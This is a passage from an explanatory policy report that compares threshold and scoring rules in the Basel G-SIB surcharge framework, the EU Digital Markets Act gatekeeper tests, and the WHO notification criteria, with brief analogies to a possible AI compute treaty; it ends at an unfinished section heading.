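| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, China Construction Bank, Barclays, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
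| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

The list has the same 29 banks as in 2025. According to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), only two changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and Mitsubishi UFJ from bucket 2 to bucket 1. The FSB attributed the moves mainly to changes in the banks' scale and structure, and the complexity category had the greatest effect on scores. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2% and Mitsubishi UFJ's will fall to 1%.

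The Committee intentionally left bucket 5 empty, as a deterrent to the largest banks growing further. Its surcharge is one percentage point above that of bucket 4, while the surcharges for the lower buckets rise in steps of half a point. If a bank reaches bucket 5, the Committee will add another bucket above it.

Like any threshold, buckets have the weakness that a tiny difference in score can greatly change a bank's capital requirement. On data for the end of 2021, Bank of America scored 331, and two points fewer would have put it in bucket 2 instead of bucket 3. For a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the higher bucket requires €2.5 billion more capital.

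### The Committee's hypothetical bank

The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* calculates scores for a hypothetical bank. The Committee had not yet added trading volume, so that version had twelve indicators, weighted equally within their categories. The bank has, for example, €2,000 billion of the sample's €80,000 billion in total exposures, which gives it a size score of 250.

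| Category | Indicator scores | Average | Score used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 300, 125, 200 | 208.3 | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 500, 2,000, 10 | 836.7 | 500 |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.7 | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | 75, 50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Overall | | | 282.5, rounded to 283 |

A score of 283 puts the bank in bucket 2, with a surcharge of 1.5%. Without the cap, its score would be (250 + 208.3 + 836.7 + 391.7 + 62.5) / 5 = 349.8, or 350 after rounding. That would put it in bucket 3, with a surcharge of 2.0%.

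Almost all of the excess comes from one indicator. The bank holds a fifth of all assets in custody, which gives it a score of 2,000 on that indicator and would add 133 points to its overall score without a cap. A bank needs 130 points to become a G-SIB, so without the cap, a bank with a fifth of the custody business and nothing else would be on the list. The cap limits the category to 100 points, even for a bank with all the world's custody, payments and underwriting business, so a bank also needs points from another category to reach 130.

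The cap also removes any incentive for a bank well above it to make small cuts or limit its growth. The invented bank could double its custody business to 40% of the sample total and still score 283. Giving up custody business would lower its score only once its share fell from 20% to below 9.9%. Adding a thirteenth indicator doesn't affect this bank either, because its substitutability average under the current weights would be at least 835, still far above the cap.

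Risk.net's *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* finds that JP Morgan and Citigroup avoided higher Basel requirements because of the cap, and that JP Morgan did so for the tenth year in a row. In the current standard, the Committee commits to look for another way to measure substitutability so that it can remove the cap, but it has not yet done so.

### Compensation in a real bank

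BNP Paribas shows how far one category can carry a bank. Araujo and colleagues give its category scores on end-2021 data:

| Size | Interconnectedness | Substitutability | Complexity | Cross-border activity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 277 | 301 | 226 | 317 | 603 | 345 |

Bucket 3 starts at 330. Four of the five category scores are below that, by 53, 29, 104 and 13 points, or 199 in total. The cross-border activity score is 273 points above it, which is enough to lift the average into bucket 3. The other four scores average 280, in the middle of bucket 2.

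If each category had its own threshold of 330, BNP Paribas would meet one of the five. An any-of rule would therefore put it in bucket 3, but a rule requiring two or more categories would not. Using the geometric mean of the five scores, which is 325, would move the bank to bucket 2, just below the cutoff for bucket 3.

Taking the arithmetic mean of the categories is reasonable if they are separate sources of harm that add up. The standard is based on this assumption but includes no test of it. The Basel Committee treats foreign business as dangerous in itself, because a bank with business in many countries is harder to wind up and its failure spreads further. If cross-border business caused serious harm only in a bank that was also very complex or very hard to replace, a rule requiring cross-border business and one of those other features would fit better.

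### When supervisors overrule the score

BNP Paribas faced a surcharge of 1.5% in 2023, rather than the 2.0% that goes with a score of 345. Supervisors had overridden the score, a power the standard reserves for exceptional cases.

The reason was the bank's high cross-border score. Euro-area countries share a banking union that jointly supervises their large banks, and the European Central Bank (ECB) argued that business between them is less risky than other foreign business. It proposed treating 66% of a bank's cross-border exposures within the union as domestic. The Basel Committee refused to change the method but accepted the adjusted score as a basis for supervisory judgement. BNP Paribas was the first bank to benefit. Its cross-border score had to fall only from 603 to 526 for its overall score to reach 329, the top of bucket 2.

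Supervisors can also override the score by adding a bank that scores below 130. They must base the decision on how much harm the bank's failure would do, and they may not consider how likely it is to fail or how good its home country's plans for winding up banks are. They also need well-documented evidence, some of it quantitative.

The standard accounts for the risk that supervisors will favour their own banks. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose lowering the bank's requirement than to propose raising it, and the reverse holds for authorities in other countries. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision, in consultation with the Committee. A treaty that let states argue over each other's tiers would face the same conflict of interest, probably more acutely, and could adopt the same rule.

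The timing of changes is also uneven. Araujo and colleagues explain that a lower surcharge takes effect in the first January after the list appears, and a higher one in the second. This gives banks time to raise capital or shrink before an increase arrives. The UN's list of poor countries is uneven in the opposite way, because leaving it is slow.

### Why equal weights do not mean equal influence

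All five categories have a weight of 20%, but they do not equally affect which banks score high. Dividing by the sample total gives every category the same average, since the shares always add up to 10,000, but the spread of scores can still differ. If most banks have similar scores in one category and very different scores in another, the second will largely determine the ranking.

Suppose two categories both have an average score of 130, with a standard deviation of 200 in the first and 50 in the second. Bank A scores 400 and 100, and Bank B scores 200 and 250. A ranks higher on the simple average, 250 to 225. But B's 250 in the second category is 2.4 standard deviations above average, while A's 400 in the first is only 1.35 above. If each score is converted to standard deviations from its category's average before the two are averaged, B ranks higher, 1.4 to 0.4.

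In *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2019), Sylvain Benoit, Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon analyze regulatory data on 119 US and international banks. They find that the categories with the widest spread dominate the overall Basel score, and that this severely distorts how much capital each bank has to hold. They propose dividing each category by its standard deviation before averaging, which would also make the cap unnecessary. They find that the adjusted scores depend mainly on things a bank controls, and less on exchange rates or what other banks do.

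More recent data allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect. In an average of five equally weighted categories, each category's contribution to the variation in the overall score is proportional to its standard deviation times its correlation with that score. Araujo and colleagues publish the correlations, and because the overall score is the average of the five categories, these are enough to work out the relative standard deviations too.

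| Category | Weight | Approximate share of the variation in overall scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-border activity | 20% | 26% |
| Complexity | 20% | 24% |
| Size and interconnectedness together | 40% | 36% |
| Substitutability | 20% | 14% |

These estimates come from rounded correlations, but they suggest that cross-border activity has nearly twice the influence of substitutability, even though the two have the same weight. The cap is probably the main reason substitutability comes last, because it cuts off the scores that differ most from the rest.

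The table puts size and interconnectedness together because their correlation is 0.86, too high to separate them reliably. Araujo and colleagues explain that a bank with a bigger balance sheet also lends more to other banks and borrows more from them, so the interconnectedness score partly measures size again. This is the double counting of correlated indicators that the OECD handbook warns about. Size therefore matters more than its 20% weight implies, but it doesn't dominate. The large Chinese banks score high on size but have relatively low overall scores because their business is mostly domestic.

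Adjusting for spread is not obviously right, however. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks differences that regulators want to know about, such as one bank holding a fifth of the world's custody assets. The adjustment makes sense if the drafters wanted each category to have equal influence on the ranking, but less sense if they wanted one percent of the world's custody business to count as much as one percent of its cross-border lending. The standard doesn't specify which of these its equal weights are meant to achieve, but the Committee's complaint that substitutability had more impact than intended suggests that it cares about influence.

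Banks want to keep the cap. They see custody and payments as low-risk services for clients, and argue that a higher surcharge would penalise the few banks able to provide them on a large scale. Araujo and colleagues give a similar account of why the Committee introduced the cap, and add that it particularly helps banks operating in the dollar market. But the score is meant to measure the damage from a bank's failure, not the risk of one, so the safety of custody is irrelevant. The damage depends on how quickly another bank could take over the service, and a bank with a fifth of the market would be hard to replace.

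Pascal Busch and colleagues try to get the weights from data in an ECB paper, *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?* (2021), using measures of systemic risk that economists estimate from market prices. Weights set this way would no longer depend on negotiation or on a default of 20% each. But market prices exist only for listed banks, and they may already reflect an expectation that governments will rescue the largest ones. The Basel Committee expressed similar doubts about models in its 2019 text, calling them very early in their development and questioning their robustness. There is nothing comparable to a share price for AI capability from which to estimate such weights.

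### A score that moves when other banks change

A bank's score depends on the other banks in the sample, because every indicator is a share of a total. Without the cap, the scores of all banks would always add up to 10,000. With 76 banks in the sample, as in 2022, the average would be about 132, almost exactly the cut-off for G-SIBs.

Suppose BNP Paribas's business stays the same while every other bank in the sample grows by 10% on every indicator. Its size score falls from 277 to about 252, its cross-border score from 603 to about 551, and its overall score from 345 to about 315, which moves it from bucket 3 to bucket 2. If BNP Paribas had also grown by 10%, its overall score would have stayed at 345.

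The score therefore does not reflect growth in the banking sector as a whole. If every bank doubled in size next year, the failure of any of them would presumably do more damage, but no bank's score or surcharge would change. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025) lists the bucket thresholds as fixed at end-2012, so they don't correct for this either.

Exchange rates also affect the scores. The Committee converts the banks' figures into euros, mostly at the rate on one day at the end of the year. A stronger dollar therefore makes American banks look bigger and all other banks look smaller, even if no bank has made a new loan.

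Changes in scores are also hard to interpret. JP Morgan's fell from 504 at the end of 2013 to 447 at the end of 2021, HSBC's from 477 to 371 and BNP Paribas's from 407 to 345. Araujo and colleagues take the general decline as a sign that the framework works, though they allow that some banks may simply be managing their scores. But the sample's total balance sheet grew over the same period, largely because of Chinese banks, and that alone lowers other banks' shares. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the combined score of Chinese banks overtook that of US banks for the first time. US scores fell in size and substitutability, though American banks need not have shrunk for this to happen.

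Scoring by shares handles mergers well, since a merged bank's score is roughly the sum of the two old ones. Before UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, the two had scores of 198 and 168, which put both in bucket 1. Together they would have scored 366, enough for bucket 3. With a separate threshold for each indicator, two banks could merge and still miss every threshold, or exceed several at once. But the score leaves out how likely a bank is to fail. Credit Suisse had fallen to 23rd place among G-SIBs, not far above the cut-off, shortly before it needed a rescuer.

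A treaty that sorted states by their share of the world's computing power would have the same properties. A state could drop out of the top tier because a rival was building data centres faster, even if its own capability was growing. The top tier would stay roughly the same size, which may appeal to negotiators who want obligations to fall on a few leading powers. But shares would be the wrong measure if the danger comes from a state's absolute capability.

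### Two scores in the United States

The US Federal Reserve avoids this problem by calculating a second score alongside the Basel one. Under a 2015 rule, it applies whichever score gives the American G-SIB a higher surcharge. The second score replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from investors and other firms that they can quickly withdraw, measured relative to the bank's own risk-weighted assets. For the other indicators, it multiplies the dollar amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by sample totals.

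Taking the higher of two surcharges amounts to an any-of rule applied to two composite scores. A bank reaches a given surcharge if either method puts it there, so a low score on one method cannot offset a high score on the other. Low and high indicators can offset each other only within the same score. The second score also counts a bank's dependence on short-term funding that could be withdrawn overnight, which adds no points under the Basel method.

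Because the coefficients are fixed, most of the second score rises as a bank grows in dollar terms, including through inflation. If all banks grow by 30% on every measure, their Basel scores stay the same. The funding part of the second score also stays the same because it is a ratio, but the rest of that score rises by 30%. A US bank with a second score of 600, of which 100 points come from short-term funding, would rise to 750, and its surcharge under the US schedule would increase from 3.0% to 4.0%.

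The gap between the US and Basel surcharges is now the widest on record, according to Walker (2026) in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*. Six US banks face higher domestic surcharges.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), issued as a proposal in March 2026, would make two main changes to the rule. It would index the US score so that it no longer rises merely because the economy grows, and it would divide the scores into narrower bands with smaller steps between them.

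Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, supports the changes. In testimony on 1 December 2026, she said that completing them, together with the wider Basel capital rules, would help banks plan ahead and make requirements reflect risk better, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She also discussed a separate plan to update fixed dollar thresholds in other rules. Her reasoning, which applies equally to the surcharge, was that a fixed threshold becomes stricter as prices rise and the economy grows, even if a bank's relative size, complexity and risk stay the same.

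The objection is that the reform would lower capital requirements at the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Walker notes that it could shrink the gap with Basel, which it would do by lowering the US surcharges. Whether that is a correction or a loosening depends on whether the damage from a bank's failure grows with its absolute size or with its size relative to the economy. If a bank and the economy both double, the government has twice the tax revenue to deal with twice the losses, which favours indexing. Indexing would also keep one advantage over the Basel method, since an indexed score would still rise if the whole banking sector grew faster than the economy, while a Basel score would not.

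Narrower bands are easier to defend because, although there are more lines to cross, a bank just above one has far less to gain from getting under it. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed setting capital surcharges in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, crossing a line would then raise required capital by $0.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

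The proposal was not yet final at the start of December 2026. Bowman said the Federal Reserve expected to complete it shortly but gave no date.

### Lowering the score at the end of the year

Most of the Basel indicators, with a combined weight of about 87%, are balances on the last day of the bank's financial year. Only payments, underwriting and trading volume are totals for the whole year. A bank can therefore lower its score by cutting some of its business in December and restoring it in January, a practice regulators call window dressing.

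In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), a study for the ECB, Markus Behn and colleagues found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at the end of the year, which lowers their surcharges. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score or could adjust their balance sheets more easily, as one would expect if the surcharges were a cause. Behn and colleagues warn that the scores may understate how important some banks are and distort their ranking, and that markets may work less well around the new year when banks withdraw services.

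A composite score makes this easier because it lets a bank choose *what* to cut. The sample totals in the Committee's 2019 example show how much the options differ. To lower its overall score by one point, a bank would have to reduce one of these by roughly the following amount:

| Indicator | Cut needed to lose one point |
| --- | --- |
| Total exposures | €40 billion |
| Claims on other countries | €20 billion |
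| Claims on other financial firms | €15 billion |
| Securities held for trading or sale | €7.5 billion |
| Assets with no observable market price | €1.5 billion |
| Assets in custody, for a bank far above the cap | No realistic cut helps |

A bank can lower its score by selling a relatively small amount of assets without a market price, but these are hard to sell quickly. Short-term loans to foreign banks are much more convenient to cut because the bank can let them expire, and because each loan counts under three indicators: total exposures, claims on other countries and claims on other financial firms. Letting about €7 billion of these loans expire lowers the score by one point. A bank with a score of 335 could get down to 329, and into a lower bucket, by holding about €42 billion less of them on one night of the year.

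Under an all-of rule, a bank could also pick the easiest indicator to cut, but it would have to get below that indicator's threshold, which may be far from its current level. Under the composite score, a bank close to the lower edge of a bucket can drop to the next one with a small cut in almost any indicator. The Committee publishes the sample totals and thresholds so that banks can see how their actions affect their scores, and this also helps them plan their cuts.

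Since the scores are relative, the banks are partly competing with each other. If all of them cut every indicator by 10% in December, no score would change. If one bank does nothing while the others cut, its score rises, so even a reluctant bank has a reason to join in.

The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on 16 October, along with a consultation on the whole scoring method. In an earlier consultation it had favoured daily averages over year-end figures, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

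## The EU Digital Markets Act: cumulative tests for gatekeepers, with alternatives inside them

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on *gatekeepers*, large companies whose online services other businesses rely on to reach customers. For example, gatekeepers must let people remove pre-installed apps from their phones and must get users' consent before combining their personal data from different services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which companies are gatekeepers and which of their services the duties cover. The Act is an EU regulation, not a treaty, and it binds companies directly.

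The Digital Markets Act uses an all-of rule with an any-of rule inside one of the criteria. The Commission can depart from the numerical thresholds in either direction, as bank supervisors can under the Basel standard. Its decisions so far give a fair idea of where the all-of rule goes wrong.

### Article 3 as a formula

Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three requirements for a company to be a gatekeeper. It must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market. It must provide a *core platform service* that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users. And it must have an entrenched and durable position, or be likely to have one soon. The Act lists ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing. The General Court (2024), which hears companies' challenges to Commission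 decisions, calls the three requirements "cumulative", so a company that fails one is not a gatekeeper.

None of the requirements is numerical, so Article 3(2) attaches thresholds to each of them. Meeting the thresholds creates a *presumption*, a classification that stands unless the company disproves it.

| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption |
| --- | --- |
| Significant impact | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, OR a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; AND the same core platform service in at least three member states |
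| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly end users AND at least 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in the last financial year |
| Entrenched and durable position | Both user numbers met in each of the last three financial years |

A service that meets the third row always meets the second as well, because the last financial year is one of the last three. The whole numerical test therefore shortens to:

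(turnover OR market value) AND three member states AND both user numbers in each of three years

How the conditions are grouped affects which companies meet the test. Article 3 puts the three-member-state condition at the end of a long sentence, just after the market value, so a reader could easily take it to apply only to companies that qualify by market value. The General Court applies it to both alternatives.

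There are two sufficient coalitions of conditions, one with turnover and one with market value, and both include all the other conditions. This resembles the journalist's rule for grading cars, with an any-of choice inside an all-of rule.

The formula also combines measures of the company (turnover and market value) with a measure of each service (user numbers). Once the Commission has designated a company, its other services have to meet only the user thresholds. Most recent disputes are therefore about whether a service is an important gateway, since the size of companies such as Apple and Amazon is not in doubt.

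A service must meet two user thresholds in each of three years, so it has to pass six tests. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would pass all six only 53% of the time. In reality, a service's user numbers are close to those of the year before, so the chance of passing all six is much higher. For a growing service, the three-year condition mainly delays the presumption, because a service that first reaches both thresholds this year has to stay above them for two more years.

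### Two ways around the numbers

Under Article 3(5), a company that meets every threshold may argue that it is, exceptionally, not a gatekeeper. Under Article 3(8), the Commission must designate a company that misses a threshold if an investigation shows that it meets all three requirements anyway. A company is thus a gatekeeper in either of two cases:

(it meets the numbers AND fails to rebut them) OR (it misses the numbers AND the Commission proves the three requirements)

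If both procedures worked perfectly, the numerical thresholds would affect only who has to prove the case and how long it takes, not which companies became gatekeepers. A company that meets the thresholds bears the burden of proof, and the Commission normally has 45 working days to designate it. The General Court describes the standard of proof as high. The company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, not just raise some doubt.

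Article 3(8) lets the Commission use its own judgement instead of the thresholds, but the all-of rule still applies, so the Commission must establish impact, gateway and durability. It can consider the company's size, structure and user numbers, as well as network effects, advantages from data and the difficulty of switching.

Such a route can recover many of the members that an all-of rule misses. In the earlier example of three independent indicators, if investigations found half of the missed members, the share caught would rise from 51% to about 76%. Investigations take time, however, and they make the rule somewhat less predictable for companies that can no longer rely on being below a threshold.

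The Commission can also designate a company that fails to report that it has met the thresholds. A company below the thresholds that persistently and significantly obstructs an investigation risks designation on the available facts. A treaty that relied on states to declare their own computing power would need a similar provision, or a state could escape an all-of rule by hiding one figure.

### ByteDance: caught by the alternative

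ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, notified the Commission in July 2023 and became a gatekeeper nine weeks later. Its exact financial figures are confidential, but the General Court's judgment shows which thresholds it met.

| Condition | ByteDance and TikTok | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU turnover of €7.5 billion | Below in 2020, 2021 and 2022 | No |
| Market value of €75 billion | Well above | Yes |
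| Three member states | All member states | Yes |
| 45 million end users | 125 million in 2022, and above 45 million in 2020 and 2021 | Yes |
| 10,000 business users | Above in all three years | Yes |

The formula gives (no OR yes) AND yes AND yes, which is yes. If the drafters had required companies to meet both the turnover and market value thresholds, TikTok would have fallen outside the presumption despite having nearly three times the required number of end users.

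ByteDance did not dispute that it met the thresholds, but argued that its impact on the internal market was small because its EU turnover was low and its market value came mainly from China. The General Court dismissed its action in July 2024. It held that missing the turnover threshold could not by itself rebut the presumption, because that would make the two alternatives, turnover and market value, cumulative in practice. It also found the origin of the market value irrelevant, since a company can use wealth from anywhere to strengthen its position in the EU.

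But the Court found that the Commission was legally wrong to call the low turnover irrelevant. A company may use low turnover, together with other evidence, to show that its market value does not reflect a real prospect of earning money from EU users. The error did not change the outcome because ByteDance's other arguments failed. So the presumption still applies to a company that fails one alternative test but meets the other, though the company can use that failure to help rebut it.

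The Court also considered *how far* ByteDance was above the thresholds. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should do this too, so a company only just above a threshold should find the presumption easier to rebut. The UN's Committee for Development Policy similarly looks at margins when it decides whether a vulnerable country can leave the least developed category. In both regimes, the counting rule ignores distance from the thresholds, but a later stage takes it into account.

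The any-of rule makes sense because its two indicators are substitutes. As the Court explains, high turnover shows that a company already earns money from its users, while a high market value suggests that it could do so soon. TikTok had launched in the EU in its current form only in 2018 and was still building its advertising business. Its owner's EU turnover at least doubled between 2020 and 2022 but stayed below the threshold. A test based on turnover alone would have identified TikTok as important some years late.

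ByteDance has appealed. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in May, still listed the appeal as pending.

### iPadOS: one number short

iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, met the business-user threshold but not the end-user one. When the Commission designated it in April 2024, after an investigation of almost eight months, it put the number of business users at eleven times the threshold. End users were close to 45 million and likely to increase. The Commission also found that both groups were locked in, for example because tablets matter a lot to makers of games.

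iPadOS fails the numerical formula, because its result is yes AND yes AND no. If the formula had instead averaged the two user numbers, each as a multiple of its threshold, iPadOS would have passed easily, scoring nearly 6 against a cut-off of 1. The Commission did not calculate an average, but its reasoning had a similar effect, because a very high value on one indicator helped to offset a narrow miss on the other.

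This is the easiest kind of case for a judgement route. The shortfall was small and probably temporary, and Apple's very similar phone operating system was already on the list. A fixed rule could also have handled it, for instance by accepting a service that reaches 90% of one threshold and at least five times the other.

### Apple Ads and Marketplace: out in two different ways

In November 2025 Apple notified the Commission that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had met all the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway. Ten weeks later the Commission agreed and designated neither.

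The European Commission left Apple Ads off the list partly because of its very limited scale in EU online advertising, according to a staff paper published with the Commission's 2026 review of the Act. The Commission had earlier accepted similar arguments for TikTok Ads and Microsoft Ads. All three services belong to companies with huge numbers of users, but they are small next to the advertising services of Google, Amazon and Meta, which are on the list.

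The thresholds could not reflect this because they are the same absolute numbers for every kind of service. 10,000 business users may be a lot for a web browser but very few for an advertising service, since the largest of those have millions of customers. A threshold based on market share, like the shares in the Basel score, would have excluded Apple Ads without any argument, but it would also have caught services that dominate tiny markets.

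In April 2025 the Commission removed Marketplace, the classified-ads service on Meta's Facebook, from the list after concluding that it had had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. This was the first time the Commission had taken a service off the list. Meta had asked for the removal in March 2024, having taken steps to exclude business sellers. It also argued that Marketplace was too small to be an important gateway, but the Commission didn't need to examine that argument because falling below the business-user threshold was enough.

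Meta got Marketplace out by lowering a single indicator, as an all-of rule allows, but this did little harm. The Act protects businesses that depend on a platform, and with hardly any businesses on Marketplace, the dependence that justified the duties is gone. This does not necessarily help Marketplace's rivals. Banks that shrink for one night in December, by contrast, remain as dangerous as before. A regime can safely let members leave by lowering an indicator when that indicator is part of the problem.

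If Marketplace's business users exceeded 10,000 again, it would have to stay above both thresholds for three consecutive years before the presumption returned, although the Commission could open an investigation sooner.

### Cloud services: missing both user numbers

The hardest decisions concern Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the EU's two largest cloud computing services, which rent out computing power and storage to other organisations. The Commission opened investigations in November 2025, reached a preliminary view in June 2026 and designated both services on 8 December 2026. They are the first cloud services to be designated (Kitson, *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*, 2026). The companies have six months to comply (Euronews, *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules*, 2026).

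The European Union included cloud computing among the core platform services from the start. Yet it designated no cloud service for more than three years after the first designations, because the user thresholds fit the cloud business badly. A shop that runs its website on AWS may count as a business user, but the shop's customers, who may never have heard of AWS, are hard to count as its end users. Companies that use the cloud only for internal work don't fit the Act's definition of business users, which covers only those who use a service to supply end users. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* calls the problem a "platform-pipeline mismatch".

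Under an all-of rule, missing any one indicator rules a candidate out, so one badly chosen indicator can leave a whole category empty. In this case, neither user number met its threshold.

The European Commission gave its preliminary reasons in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). For significant impact, it cited both companies' existing status as gatekeepers for other services. For the gateway requirement, it cited their turnover, capacity and investment, large user bases, high switching costs, and wide range of connected services and AI tools. For durability, it cited their leading positions over many years. In its final decisions, the Commission found that proprietary technical features make switching providers difficult, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first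 DMA gatekeepers*.

*Clouded Judgment*, a brief from the US-based International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), objects to the preliminary view. It accepts that the Commission may designate cloud services, but argues that the Commission confused being large with being a gatekeeper. The services met neither user threshold, so these would be the first designations to rest entirely on judgement. ICLE insists that the Commission must prove each requirement separately.

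The objection has some force on the gateway requirement. High switching costs are evidence that a shop would struggle to leave AWS, but not that it needs AWS to reach its customers, who would presumably find the same website on another provider's servers. Turnover and investment are even less relevant to that question, and they partly repeat the evidence for significant impact. But Article 3(8) lists size and switching costs among the things the Commission should consider. And if a gateway had to be something customers knowingly pass through, hardly any cloud service could qualify, and there would be no point in listing cloud computing as a core platform service.

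Designation by judgement is also slow, though faster than amending the Act. The cloud investigations took almost 13 months, compared with nine weeks for ByteDance, and the duties will apply only from June 2027. That is a long time in a market that AI is changing quickly.

### Three tests, or size measured several times

The all-of rule keeps the list of gatekeepers short. In April 2026 the list contained seven companies with 23 services. The rule seems less effective at excluding unimportant services of large companies.

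Several services met the thresholds but were not designated, including Apple Ads, Apple Maps, TikTok Ads and Microsoft Ads. An all-of rule over independent indicators should include almost no services by mistake, so even these four are a lot compared with the 23 that were designated.

The likely explanation is that the thresholds are less separate than the requirements behind them. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) described them as thresholds for "size, user number and market position", but user numbers also measure size, and the Act measures market position by the same user numbers over a longer period. Large companies also tend to have services with many users, so passing one threshold makes passing the others more likely. None of the thresholds measures lock-in or the lack of alternatives, which make a gateway powerful.

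Other combinations of the same indicators would not have solved the problem. The table applies some of these combinations to the services above, assuming that iPadOS had enough business users in all three years.

| Rule | TikTok | iPadOS | AWS and Azure | Apple Ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Act's thresholds | In | Out | Out | In |
| Turnover and market value both required | Out | Out | Out | In |
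| Either user number is enough | In | In | Out | In |
| Company size is enough | In | In | In | In |
| The Commission's decisions | In | In | In | Out |

Letting either user number suffice would have made the iPadOS investigation unnecessary. It would not have covered the cloud services, which met neither number. Apple Ads qualifies under every rule. Only the last rule before the Commission's own decisions covers all the services that the Commission wanted, and it would also cover every minor core platform service that a large company runs in three member states. The combination rule caused the iPadOS problem, but the cloud and advertising problems come from the choice of indicators. Using different indicators for different kinds of service, such as share of revenue for cloud computing and advertising, would probably help more.

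The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) finds the Act fit for purpose and proposes no amendment, so the thresholds and the way they combine stay the same. It presents the cloud investigations as evidence that the Act's tools for adapting to new markets work. That view is reasonable while such cases are few. But if the Commission had to investigate every important cloud or AI service individually, the thresholds would determine gatekeeper status only in the older markets the drafters designed them for.

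AI services are not one of the ten kinds of core platform service. In the consultation for the Act's review, many respondents asked the Commission to apply the Act to them fully, and the Commission is considering whether some of them count as virtual assistants, which are on the list. Until it decides that they do, an AI service that fits no other category remains outside the Act however many people use it, because Article 3(8) only allows the Commission to overlook a missed threshold.

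## The WHO notification test: two of four questions, and a short list that always counts

The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about health events that could endanger other countries, from outbreaks to chemical spills. WHO describes them as legally binding on 196 countries. The test in Annex 2 has four questions, and a government must report an event if the answer to at least two of them is yes.

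This is a k-of-n rule, like the UN's rule for leaving the least developed country category. But the four questions have no numerical thresholds, so an official has to use judgement to answer them, and that official works for the government that would have to send the report.

### Two of four, with alternatives inside each question

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the Annex. The Annex splits each question into smaller ones, and a yes to any of them counts as a yes to the whole question.

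| Question | Any one of these is enough for a yes |
| --- | --- |
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases or deaths for the place, time or population; potential for a high impact; a need for outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | It is unusual; it is unexpected from a public health perspective |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar events in other states; any factor that points to cross-border movement |
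| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events led to restrictions before; the suspected source is a traded product; a link to an international gathering or a busy tourist area; questions from foreign officials or international media |

The smaller questions make the test much easier to meet than a plain two-of-four rule. Suppose a harmless event has an independent 10% chance of a mistaken yes on each of the eleven smaller questions. It then has about a 26% chance of getting a yes on at least two of the four main questions. If the Annex had only the main questions, with the same 10% chance of a mistaken yes on each, the chance would be about 5%.

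If an event gets fewer than two yes answers, the government must reassess it when more information becomes available. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, a state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event meets the test.

The drafters started with an any-of rule. In a working draft of April 2002, which the Pacific disease surveillance network PPHSN (2017) posted online, any one of three conditions was enough: an event that was both serious and unusual or unexpected, a significant risk of international spread, or a significant risk of restrictions. Every event that gets two yes answers today would also have met the draft test. Of the events that met the draft test, the final rule leaves out only those whose single yes is for spread or restrictions, such as a familiar mild infection that travellers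 carry across borders.

### Four diseases that skip the questions

Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The whole test is therefore:

(a case of a listed disease) OR (at least two of four questions answered yes)

The Annex's reason for this override is that such a case "is unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact", which in effect answers the first two questions in advance.

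A second list includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. An event involving a disease on this list must always go through the four questions, but it is not automatically notifiable. The two lists are easy to confuse. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), a study that WHO commissioned, treats diseases on both as automatically notifiable.

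Even a fixed list doesn't remove all disagreement. When researchers asked national officials about an invented case of wild polio, at least 9% of the offices did not answer that it had to be reported to WHO. The officials had to work through the four questions for this case too, which may have confused some of them.

### What the 2025 amendments changed

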